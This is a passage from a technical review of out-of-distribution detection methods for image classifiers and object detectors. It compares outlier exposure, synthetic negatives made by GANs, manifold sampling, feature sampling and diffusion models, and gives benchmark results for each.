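Hendrycks and colleagues avoided most of this bias by choosing λ, their weight on the outlier term, with separate validation outliers. These outliers were uniform noise and altered versions of familiar images, made for example by averaging two photographs or shuffling the patches of one. They used the same λ for every test set. Some test sets also contained random noise, though of a different kind, so those results are less independent of the validation outliers than the results on real photographs.

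The same concern applies when the training outliers come from the same source as the test data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant-disease images, includes a classifier with an extra class trained on known, labelled outliers. The paper calls that classifier's result "an upper bound of sorts", since a developer rarely knows in advance which outliers will appear.

### Does more variety provably help?

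Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for variety. Their detector h labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar, and trains on M examples of familiar data and auxiliary outliers. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on the test mix is at most the sum of six terms:

- Training error: the share of the training examples that h labels wrongly.
- Reducible error: how far h differs from an ideal detector for the training mix, weighted by the difference between the training and test densities. Good training should bring this close to zero.
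- Distribution shift error: the largest disagreement, on the test mix, between any detector that is ideal for the training mix and one that is ideal for the test mix.
- Complexity: how easily the chosen family of detectors can fit random labels.
- Sampling error: √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)). For 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.004.
- Unavoidable error: four times the lowest test error that any detector in the family can achieve.

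Adding new kinds of outlier to the training data reduces the distribution shift error or leaves it unchanged. Suppose half of all test inputs are familiar, and the other half are house numbers, furniture and animals in equal numbers. Suppose also that every detector accepts all familiar inputs, and either flags or accepts all inputs of each unfamiliar kind. If the training outliers are all house numbers, four detectors are perfect on the training data, because a detector can flag both of the other kinds, either one, or neither. The worst one accepts both and is wrong on a third of test inputs. If the training outliers also include furniture, two detectors remain, and the worse one accepts animals and is wrong on a sixth.

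This proves that the upper bound falls, but the actual error may not fall. Training on house numbers alone might by luck produce the detector that also flags furniture and animals, which makes no errors. Training on house numbers and furniture might produce the one that accepts animals. Adding furniture would then lower the bound from a third to a sixth but raise the actual error from zero to a sixth.

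The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The auxiliary outliers are a subset of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector could meet.
- The more varied set contains everything in the less varied one. The theorem therefore doesn't compare furniture with animals, or a few images of many classes with many images of a few.
- Training makes the first two terms small, and some detector in the family does well on the test mix.
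- The detectors are neural networks flexible enough to approximate the ideal answer on every kind of outlier at once.

The last assumption weakens the result. A family that flexible can also fit random labels, which makes the complexity term large, so the bound may be too high to be a useful estimate of the detector's actual error. The family also contains detectors that are perfect on the training outliers and wrong on all others. The evidence for training on varied outliers therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

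### Getting more variety from the same outliers

Collecting outliers is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried to make a fixed set more varied. Their method, diverseMix, blends two outliers pixel by pixel:

x_mix = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j.

In this formula, λ is the first image's share of the blend. The method draws λ at random, but tends to give more weight to the image that the current model scores as more familiar. The model is closest to accepting that image, so it should learn the most from it. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes an earlier method, MixOE, which instead blends a familiar image with an outlier.

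The theoretical case for diverseMix assumes that a blend of two outlier classes belongs to neither and counts as a new kind of outlier. A blend of a sofa and a lamp is new, but a self-driving car is unlikely to see many such objects, so the experiments again matter more than the theory.

In this table, FPR95 is the percentage of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar images, averaged over six test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues used the opposite convention, so their figures are not directly comparable.

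| Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.4 | 16.3 |
| Noise added to half of them | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary blending | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| diverseMix | 1.9 | 8.5 |

Blending helps, and choosing the weights adaptively helps further. Yao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from changing what the image shows, because alterations that leave the object recognisable did worse. Their results for one such alteration, random colour changes, don't clearly support this. In the main comparison, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 8.8%, worse than unaltered outliers, but in the appendix it is 4.3%, which is better than unaltered outliers and close to ordinary blending. The CIFAR-100 figures conflict in the same way, at 24.4% and 14.5%.

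The gains were smaller on larger photographs. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the other 800 as outliers, ordinary outlier exposure lowered FPR95 from 70.4% to 59.1% on new classes similar to the familiar ones. On more distant images, such as textures, it was no better than softmax, at 55.0% against softmax's 54.5%. diverseMix lowered FPR95 to 48.6% on the distant images but was slightly worse than ordinary outlier exposure on the similar classes, at 59.8%.

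Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, add variety by altering the training outliers. Their method, DivOE, uses several small PGD-style gradient steps to change an outlier so that its penalty rises. Each step makes the model more confident about the outlier, and training then lowers that confidence. DivOE alters only part of each batch. Altering every outlier could make detection worse than ordinary outlier exposure, and allowing large changes removed the benefit.

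DivOE improved on ordinary outlier exposure in tests by Zhu and colleagues, including on ImageNet, where FPR95 fell from 61.9% to 60.1%. Yao and colleagues got a different ranking on the CIFAR datasets. The table compares FPR95 (%) from the two papers and includes POEM, which selects informative outliers from a large pool.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Zhu | CIFAR-10, Yao | CIFAR-100, Zhu | CIFAR-100, Yao |
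|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.8 | 9.7 | 27.7 | 19.5 |
| MixOE | 13.6 | 14.5 | 35.3 | 27.7 |
| POEM | 17.8 | 2.5 | 26.5 | 15.1 |
| DivOE | 11.7 | 11.4 | 24.8 | 18.9 |
| diverseMix | – | 1.9 | – | 8.5 |

Of the methods in this table, POEM ranks last on CIFAR-10 in Zhu and colleagues' paper and second in Yao and colleagues' paper. DivOE beats ordinary outlier exposure in the first paper but loses to it in the second. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers with TinyImageNet as outliers, while Yao and colleagues trained new ones with crops from 1,000 ImageNet classes and took some baseline figures from the POEM paper. DivOE may add less when the outliers are already varied, but the training procedures differ too much to be sure. Differences of two or three points between these methods may not hold with another set of outliers.

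### Recent results

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, still consider methods based on outlier exposure the most effective family but object to the uniform target. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and training towards equal probabilities erases that information. Their method softens the model's own prediction and uses the result as the target. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 changes these to 54%, 26% and 20%, so truck stays first but with much less confidence. The method learns the temperature during training.

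Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, AOE lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points for outliers similar to the familiar data and 2.5 points for distant ones. On 200 ImageNet classes, the reductions were 2.0 and 2.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was only 0.6 points for similar outliers but 9.1 for distant ones.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the outliers to shape the network's internal features. The method learns one set of directions that describes how familiar features vary and another for the outliers, then compares how well each set reconstructs a new image. The paper reports better results than other recent methods on several benchmarks. But the second set describes only the training outliers, so both sets may reconstruct an object unlike either group poorly, which makes the comparison less informative.

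*BootOOD* (2025) raises the related concern that even carefully chosen outliers from outside collections may miss the fine distinctions between familiar classes and new ones that closely resemble them. It instead constructs artificial outliers from the features of the familiar images.

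## Should made-up negatives lie close to the known data?

Blending and altering outliers adds variety but still requires a collection of outliers to start from. To avoid needing one, Lee and colleagues proposed generating negatives just outside the region that familiar data occupy. They reasoned that a classifier with low confidence there would also have low confidence everywhere farther out.

### A hundred outliers in a box

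Lee and colleagues illustrated the idea with two classes of points in a plane, each drawn from a normal distribution. They trained a small network with their confidence loss, which rewards equal class probabilities on outliers. When they scattered 100 training outliers over a box from −50 to 50 in both directions, the network still gave confident predictions in regions near the data that contained no familiar points. When they drew the 100 outliers from −20 to 20 instead, its confidence was high only on the familiar points and low everywhere else in the larger box.

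The larger box has an area of 10,000, so only about 16 of its 100 outliers fall inside the smaller one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that more outliers would solve the problem in two dimensions. The smaller box has one outlier per 16 square units, the same density as a grid with a spacing of 4. Covering the larger box at that spacing takes 25 × 25 = 625 points. In ten dimensions it takes 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

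Staying close to the data reduces this number but doesn't make it manageable. A grid over the smaller box needs 10 points per dimension instead of 25, but that is still ten billion points in ten dimensions. The proposal therefore depends on placing a few outliers well and on their effect spreading to areas they don't cover.

### A generator that aims for the edge

To place the outliers, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random numbers into images. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues added a term that involves the classifier:

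min_G max_D β · E_G[KL(U ‖ p(x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

The KL term is the penalty from the confidence loss, now averaged over generated images. It is small where the classifier is unsure, so it pushes the generator away from typical examples of a class. The term with log D(x) rewards the discriminator for recognising real images, and the last term rewards it for recognising generated ones. The generator lowers the last term by making images that the discriminator mistakes for real, which keeps its images near the data.

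Invented numbers for two classes, with β = 1, show how the terms balance. The generator prefers the lowest total.

| Generated image | Class probabilities | D(x) | KL penalty | log(1 − D(x)) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of one class | 99%, 1% | 0.50 | 1.61 | −0.69 | 0.92 |
| At the edge of the data | 60%, 40% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Far away | 50%, 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

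Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. The classifier learns to label familiar images and to give low-confidence predictions for generated ones.

The table below shows the percentage of outliers that the maximum softmax probability detected while accepting 95% of familiar images. The "real outliers" column is for the classifiers described earlier, which were trained on one outside dataset.

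| Familiar data | Test outliers | Ordinary loss | Real outliers | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (seen in training) | 90.1 |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| House numbers | LSUN scenes | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 13.7 | 99.8 (seen in training) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

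The GAN used no outside data, yet it improved every row over the ordinary loss. Lee and colleagues also report that it beat training on real outliers when the test outliers were new. This is clearly true for CIFAR-10, where training on house numbers had worsened the results, but for the house-number classifier, training on real outliers worked about a point better. Even with the GAN, the CIFAR-10 classifier missed 61% of the scenes.

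In an appendix, they added a term that makes the generated images differ more from one another. The share of scenes caught rose from 39.1% to 49.1%, but the share of house numbers caught fell from 25.4% to 13.2%, slightly below the share caught with the ordinary loss. More variety helped with some new inputs and hurt with others, although results from single GAN training runs can vary a good deal.

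### Why low confidence need not spread outward

The argument for boundary samples assumes that if a model's confidence is low at the edge of the known data, it stays low farther out. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence eventually rises again.

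A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. A ray from the origin must therefore eventually stay in one region, where each class score changes at a constant rate along the ray. The class with the fastest-rising score then leads the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The exception is when classes tie for the fastest rate, which almost never happens unless training enforces it.

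Suppose a ray crosses the edge of the data and is already in its last region. At a distance t beyond the edge, let the scores for two classes be

- A: 3 + 0.3t
- B: 3 + 0.1t

At the edge, where t = 0, the scores are equal and both classes get 50%. An outlier there has a KL penalty of zero, so further training on it doesn't change the model. It constrains the scores only at that point, not their slopes. The gap between the scores is 0.2t, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2t)), which rises to 73% at t = 5, 95% at t = 15 and 99.995% at t = 50.

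Dividing all the scores by a constant, as ODIN does, only moves the overconfident region farther away. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fall to zero with distance from the training points, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those points. The overconfidence therefore comes from the architecture and isn't common to all classifiers.

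Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this theorem to argue against the boundary proposal. They repeated the toy experiment with two normally distributed classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and treated everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier. They trained the network with the confidence loss on outliers close to the two clusters. When they tested it over the whole box from −50 to 50, the network was highly confident about many of the distant points. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

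This seems to contradict the result of Lee and colleagues, whose network was unsure all the way out to 50. The difference is probably that their outliers filled a box instead of lying close to the clusters. In the example with two linear scores, a second outlier at t = 15 would have a penalty of 0.86, because the network gives A 95% there. The only way to remove both penalties is to make the slopes equal, and then the network stays unsure along the whole ray. Outliers at several distances can therefore keep the network unsure far from the clusters, which a thin layer of outliers cannot do. When Vernekar and colleagues drew their training outliers from the entire box, the confidence loss worked well.

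The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so a deer a thousand times farther along the ray is not a possible image. This limit weakens the objection, though less than one might expect. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that made a classifier 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1. On all four datasets tested, ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

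### Does the generator find the whole edge?

Vernekar and colleagues also objected to how Lee and colleagues had tested the generator. In the toy demonstration, the generated points lined the edge of the data, but the classifier guiding them had already trained on outliers sampled around that edge. Without those outliers, and after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of the edge and varied little.

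The objective may contribute to this. If the classifier is wrongly confident about a distant image, the KL penalty for that image is high, so the generator avoids producing it. The classifier is then never trained on the image where it most needs correction.

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed that part of the objective. Their generator produces images that don't resemble the training data but that the classifier is confident about, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about them. Trained on handwritten characters, the boundary GAN produced what looked like complete characters, which are poor negatives because the classifier should accept them. The reversed version produced fragments of characters. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it raised the average AUROC on house numbers, ImageNet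 and LSUN by about 12% over the boundary GAN. This is evidence against keeping negatives close to the edge of the known data, although each generated image still corrects the classifier in only one place.

### A class for rejected inputs

Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a reject class and training the network to assign outliers to it, rather than training the network to give every class equal probability on outliers. In their toy experiment, a network trained this way on the same nearby outliers correctly rejected the distant points.

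We can see a likely reason by adding a reject class with a score of 4 + 0.8t to the two linear scores. Its probability is 58% at the edge and 99.98% at t = 15. The network still becomes extremely confident far away, but in rejecting the input. Because the reject score has to be low on familiar data and high at the edge, it is rising quickly as the ray leaves the data, and it tends to keep rising. This isn't guaranteed, as Vernekar and colleagues admit. If the reject score were 4 + 0.2t, A would overtake it at t = 10.

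In Lee and colleagues' own comparison, which used photographs of house numbers as outliers, the confidence loss did better than an extra reject class. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that this was because the generated outliers didn't follow the edge of the data well. The outliers in that comparison weren't generated, but the explanation still works in a modified form. House numbers lie on one side of the CIFAR-10 images instead of surrounding them, and training a reject class only on digits doesn't teach it to score highest on inputs that lie in other directions.

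An error predictor with a right-or-wrong target resembles the reject class more than it resembles the confidence loss. Its target for a made-up negative is "wrong", so its score can keep increasing, whereas the confidence loss requires exactly equal probabilities across classes. If the predictor's alarm score rises from the familiar data to the negatives, it will probably keep rising for some distance beyond them. Nearby negatives are therefore more promising for error predictors than the theorem alone suggests, provided the negatives surround the data.

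### Along the surface and away from it

Surrounding the data with made-up negatives is hard because inputs can differ from the data in so many directions. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, divided these directions into two groups. They assumed that real images lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface makes a handwritten 3 wider or more slanted, while moving away from it produces something that isn't a natural image of a digit, such as a 3 with faint speckles in the background.

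They trained a conditional variational autoencoder to find the surface. Its encoder compresses an image x of a given class into a short code z (8 numbers for handwritten digits), and its decoder g turns the code back into an image. They then made two kinds of negatives.

For an off-manifold negative, they computed the Jacobian of the decoder, which lists how every pixel changes when each number in the code changes. These changes are the directions along the surface. They picked a random direction v of length 1 at right angles to all of them and moved the image by a random distance β between 0.1 and 1:

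x′ = x + βv.

For an on-manifold negative, they changed the code instead. They fitted a normal distribution to the codes of each class, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and found the Mahalanobis distance r that enclosed 95% of them. They drew new codes at exactly that distance,

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = r²,

and decoded them into images.

The off-manifold negatives mostly had altered backgrounds, while the on-manifold ones had altered digits or clothes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, an off-manifold negative changes x₂, which never varies in familiar data, so the detector learns much the same thing from it as from an adversarial attack. An on-manifold negative extends x₁ beyond its usual range, so it could help with the object at (10, 0), where adversarial attacks could not.

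Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of made-up negatives together. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of outliers the classifier accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar images. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Familiar data | Test outliers | Softmax | Boundary GAN | Manifold negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
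| Digits | clothing | 1.6 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Clothing | digits | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Five clothing classes | the other five | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
| Digits 0 to 4 | digits 5 to 9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |

The improvement is large in four rows. It disappears when the classifier is trained on the digits 0 to 4 and has to reject 5 to 9, where plain softmax confidence did best. The new digits may lie so close to the known ones that negatives placed 95% of the way out don't separate them.

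A further test, directly relevant to the far-field argument, used random points on a sphere as outliers. The sphere's radius was the distance from the origin to the farthest training image, and pixel values were not limited. With clothing as the familiar data, the boundary GAN's classifier accepted 99.3% of the outliers and the new classifier accepted 0.6%.

Some of the margins are probably too large. Vernekar and colleagues chose their settings for clothing using letters as outliers, and letters resemble the digits in the test. They also computed two alarm scores and reported the better one. The published results cover only small greyscale images and always combine the two kinds of negative, so they don't show how much each kind contributed.

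Covering every direction away from the surface would take many negatives. Vernekar and colleagues encode each 784-pixel digit image as 8 numbers, which leaves 776 such directions at every training image. They found that a few negatives were enough for good detection on these datasets, but they hadn't yet tried colour photographs.

### Near and far negatives compared

Researchers use a similar distinction for test inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines near-OOD inputs as those close to the training set and therefore easy to confuse with it. Far-OOD inputs differ greatly from the training set and are easy to detect. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox would be near-OOD and a house would be far-OOD.

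Negatives far from the known data can fail to protect against inputs close to it. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about smoothed random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. This reduced the share of house numbers that their CIFAR-10 classifier accepted from 78.3% to 14.6%, but the share of CIFAR-100 images it accepted barely changed, from 71.5% to 72.0%. When they trained on the highest-confidence point found near each noise image, the classifier accepted 11.8% of house numbers and 71.1% of CIFAR-100 images.

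Real outliers gave a different result in a study of sensor recordings. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) called an outlier near if it came from the same kind of sensor as the familiar data, such as another set of heartbeat recordings, and far if it came from a different kind. They trained on far outliers and tested on near ones, and also did the reverse. The table gives FPR95, again the percentage of outliers accepted. UCR is an archive of single-channel recordings, and UEA is an archive of multichannel recordings. The last column shows the results with MixOE blending added.

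| Archive | Trained on | Tested on | No outliers | With outliers | With blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | far | near | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| UCR | near | far | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| UEA | far | near | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| UEA | near | far | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Far outliers helped with near inputs in both archives, though only slightly in UCR. Near outliers made detection of far inputs worse in UEA until blending made them more varied. The decline came entirely from the group that combines the less common sensor types, where detection worsened from 1.3% to 5.6%. Detection improved slightly for each of the five most common types. The far outliers were much more numerous and came from many kinds of sensor, so their advantage may come from variety rather than distance. That would fit the noise results, since noise is distant but all of one kind.

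*ARES* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) argues most strongly for distant negatives. Its method blends each training photograph with a fractal image, blends the resulting features with one another, and uses the least probable ones as negatives. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it accepted 8.6% of outliers on average, compared with 32.3% for VOS, which samples features at the low-probability edge of each class. Leaving out the fractals kept the negatives near the familiar data and raised the share of LSUN scenes accepted (FPR95) from 6.0% to 11.3%.

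Neither comparison isolates the effect of distance. The fractals also change the familiar images the classifier trains on, and blending images with fractals is known to help detection even without negatives. ARES trained for 500 passes through the data, while most competing methods trained for 100. With 100 passes, ARES averaged 13.5%. On the LSUN scenes used to test the fractals, VOS scored 8.4%, better than ARES without fractals. Most test images were also unlike CIFAR-10, so the results provide little evidence about inputs close to the known data.

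Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) defend nearby negatives in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*. They argue that unseen animal breeds test an animal classifier more seriously than industrial objects do. Their method starts from the average features of a class and moves in directions where familiar features hardly vary. It stops where the result is stranger than 95% to 99% of held-out familiar images. Nearer negatives would be inseparable from real images, and farther ones would be so easy that the classifier would learn nothing from them. They report better results than earlier methods on near-OOD tests. In the terms used above, their negatives are off-manifold, and they are made from features instead of pixels.

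A negative close to the known data must still be a real negative. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) requires it to lie near the edge of the data but differ in meaning, and notes that the right way to make one depends on the domain. An upside-down photograph of a car might be a reasonable negative, but an upside-down handwritten 6 is a 9, which is still a valid digit.

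Made-up negatives close to the known data also seem to help detect inputs far from it. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector trained on generated images near the boundary beat all competing methods on far-OOD tests. On near-OOD tests, it trailed methods trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while it had used only 50,000. Training on many familiar images may therefore help more with near inputs than training on made-up negatives, because familiar images show where the known classes end.

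The cleanest test would vary only the negatives' distance from the known data. The thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) comes close, testing six values of the variance that controls how far generated images stray from 100 ImageNet classes. Mild values gave useful negatives. At the largest value, 0.2, the images no longer resembled the known classes and didn't help the classifier learn a tight boundary around them. Han and Zhang's mentors also learned most from the smallest perturbations, though their test images were only mildly perturbed too.

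## How are synthetic negatives generated today, and what can go wrong with them?

Lee and colleagues had to train an image generator alongside the classifier to get their negatives. Some newer methods avoid this by generating the values that a late layer of the main model would compute for an image, without generating the image itself. Others use text to steer an existing large image generator.

### Sampling features

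Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced virtual outlier synthesis, which samples negatives from the features in a network's penultimate layer. They applied it mainly to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. During training, VOS repeats four steps:

1. Collect the features of 1,000 recent objects from each known class.
2. Fit a normal distribution to each class, with its own mean and a covariance matrix that all classes share.
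3. Draw 10,000 random feature vectors from each distribution and keep the least probable one.
4. Pass the kept vectors through the last layer to get logits z_k, and train the model to separate them from real objects by their energy, E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The energy is low when at least one logit is large. A small extra network converts the energy into a probability that the object is familiar, and this probability is the alarm score at run time.

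Step 3 is the only step that keeps known objects out of the negatives, and it is a weak filter when there are many features. With two uncorrelated features, the least probable of 10,000 draws lies about 4.4 standard deviations from the class mean, more than three times as far as an average draw. With 1,000 features, an average draw lies 31.6 standard deviations away and the least probable one about 34.3, only 9% farther. With such a small margin, the filter reliably keeps known objects out only if real features follow the fitted distribution closely.

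Du and colleagues trained an object detector on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes, and tested it on unfamiliar objects from COCO. When each method was set to accept 95% of familiar objects, VOS accepted 47.5% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 56.9% for the energy score without outlier training and 60.9% for the boundary GAN. Training on real outliers was still slightly better than VOS, with an AUROC of 90.2% against 88.7%.

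Others have had trouble reproducing this advantage in image classification. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that VOS accepted 80.5% of outliers on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.4% for the plain energy score. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) reports almost no difference on CIFAR-10, and its results for VOS had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs.

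Li and Zhang argue that VOS can place outliers inside the known classes, although their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the features, which can distort distances. Their own method, HamOS, searches the space between classes. It scales all features to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and starts at the midpoint between two neighbouring class centres. From there it moves by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique that treats the current point like a rolling ball. The ball gets a random push, rolls for several steps while the slope bends its path, and comes to rest at the next candidate. The slope depends on

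P(z) = (d_u(z) + d_v(z)) / 2,

where d_u(z) is the distance from z to its k-th nearest training example in class u, and d_v(z) is the same for class v. A long run visits each place in proportion to P.

Suppose the two classes are tight clusters at right angles to each other. The midpoint is 0.77 from both, so P is 0.77 there. P is 1.41 at a point at right angles to both clusters. The sampler favours the second point by a factor of only 1.8, so it collects outliers at many distances instead of settling at the farthest. HamOS keeps known content out by estimating how densely familiar features fill the area around each candidate and rejecting the candidate if that density is much higher than at the starting midpoint.

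HamOS trains the network with the usual classification loss, a contrastive loss that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, and a loss meant to keep the outliers from matching any class. Its alarm score is the distance to the k-th nearest familiar feature. The table gives FPR95, which here is the percentage of outliers accepted. CIDER uses the same contrastive loss but no outliers.

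| Familiar data | VOS | CIDER | HamOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.4 | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| ImageNet | 46.0 | 46.3 | 44.6 |

Comparison with CIDER, the most informative baseline, shows that the outliers contribute 5.8, 3.0 and 1.7 points. On the two CIFAR datasets, most of HamOS's lead over VOS therefore seems to come from the contrastive loss and the distance score rather than better outliers.

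### Generating whole images

Dream-OOD, a method in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, combines the two approaches. It samples an outlying feature vector, then uses a diffusion model to turn it into an image. Diffusion models make images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by text. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes generated images as better negatives than sampled features, but criticises earlier methods for relying on rough heuristics to find prompts near the boundary.

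SynOOD, the method of *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from a familiar photograph, such as one of a panda:

1. A language model that accepts images lists everything in the picture except the main object, such as bamboo and a railing.
2. A diffusion model partly redraws the photograph, using this list as its prompt.
3. An ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the energy of the result. The gradient of the energy shows how to change the diffusion model's starting noise so that the next version looks less familiar.
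4. After three rounds, the setting remains but the bamboo has taken over from the panda. In one published example, lipsticks became flowers.

The detector is built on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 "negative labels", which are words for other things:

S(x) = s(x, known) / (s(x, known) + s(x, negative)).

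Here, s is the sum of the similarities to all labels in a group, and a low S means the image is probably unfamiliar. Training uses 50,000 familiar photographs paired with their redrawn versions. It adjusts a small layer on top of CLIP to move each redrawn image towards a matching negative label, then separately adjusts about half of the negative labels' features.

With ImageNet as the familiar data, SynOOD accepted 14.3% of outliers on average. NegLabel, which uses the same score without the training, accepted 25.4%, and CSP, the best competitor in the paper's comparison, accepted 17.5%. The paper's headline improvement of 11 points is over NegLabel, and the lead over CSP is about three points. The gain also varies between datasets. Errors on the Places scene photographs fell from 35.6% to 12.1%, while those on SUN, another set of scenes, stayed at 20.5%. Negatives that turn the background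 into the subject should help with both, so it's unclear what the detector learned from them.

### Painting strange objects into street scenes

A score for each box is useless if the detector never draws a box around the deer. Ordinary detectors learn to treat everything without a label as background, and VOS can't correct this, because it only changes how the model judges boxes it has already drawn. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, instead put unknown objects into the training photographs and labelled them. They call the method SynOE-OD:

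1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street. The list has 90 entries, from alligators to vacuum cleaners.
2. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a known object, such as a car, or onto an empty stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, checks what the painted region shows and draws a tight box around it.
4. A detector trains on the edited photographs with one extra class for all unknown objects.

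The main training set had 10,702 street photographs from nuImages, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 generated ones. The table compares SynOE-OD with VOS and with a detector trained only on known objects. For that last detector, any box counted as an alarm. Each cell gives the percentage of unknown objects found, with the number of false alarms in brackets. All the unknown objects in these tests are real.

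| Test | Known objects only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5 (144) | 2.9 (17) | 85.2 (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9 (6,772) | 39.8 (2,359) | 57.3 (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 28.7 (3,932) | 17.3 (921) | 64.6 (2,565) |

Grounding DINO provides a stronger baseline because it can look for unknown objects without extra training. Ilyas and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms and tighter boxes. The best published results from prompting were 48.5% on RoadObstacle, 22.7% on RoadAnomaly and 22.7% on Fishyscapes. After training on the generated objects, Grounding DINO reached 55.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, respectively.

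The extra class worked here, although Du and colleagues had found it worse than their energy loss for sampled features, with an FPR95 of 65.3% against 47.5%. The results may differ because a painted object, unlike a sampled feature, also teaches the detector where to draw a box.

### How many outliers, and which ones?

Ilyas and colleagues varied the share of generated outliers while keeping the number of photographs fixed. The figures are AP (%) for a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone.

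| Test | No outliers | 25% kept | 50% kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| LostAndFound | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Known objects | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

Using a quarter of the outliers gives more than 90% of the benefit on every test. It lowers performance on known objects by only 0.4 points, a drop that Ilyas and colleagues describe as unmeasurable.

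The quality of the boxes matters far more than the number of outliers. Training the detector on the original boxes instead of Grounding DINO's tighter ones reduced AP from 46.9% to 1.3% on RoadObstacle and from 29.3% to 1.9% on LostAndFound. Part of this drop may come from the metric, since a box that fits too loosely counts as an error under AP even if the detector found the object.

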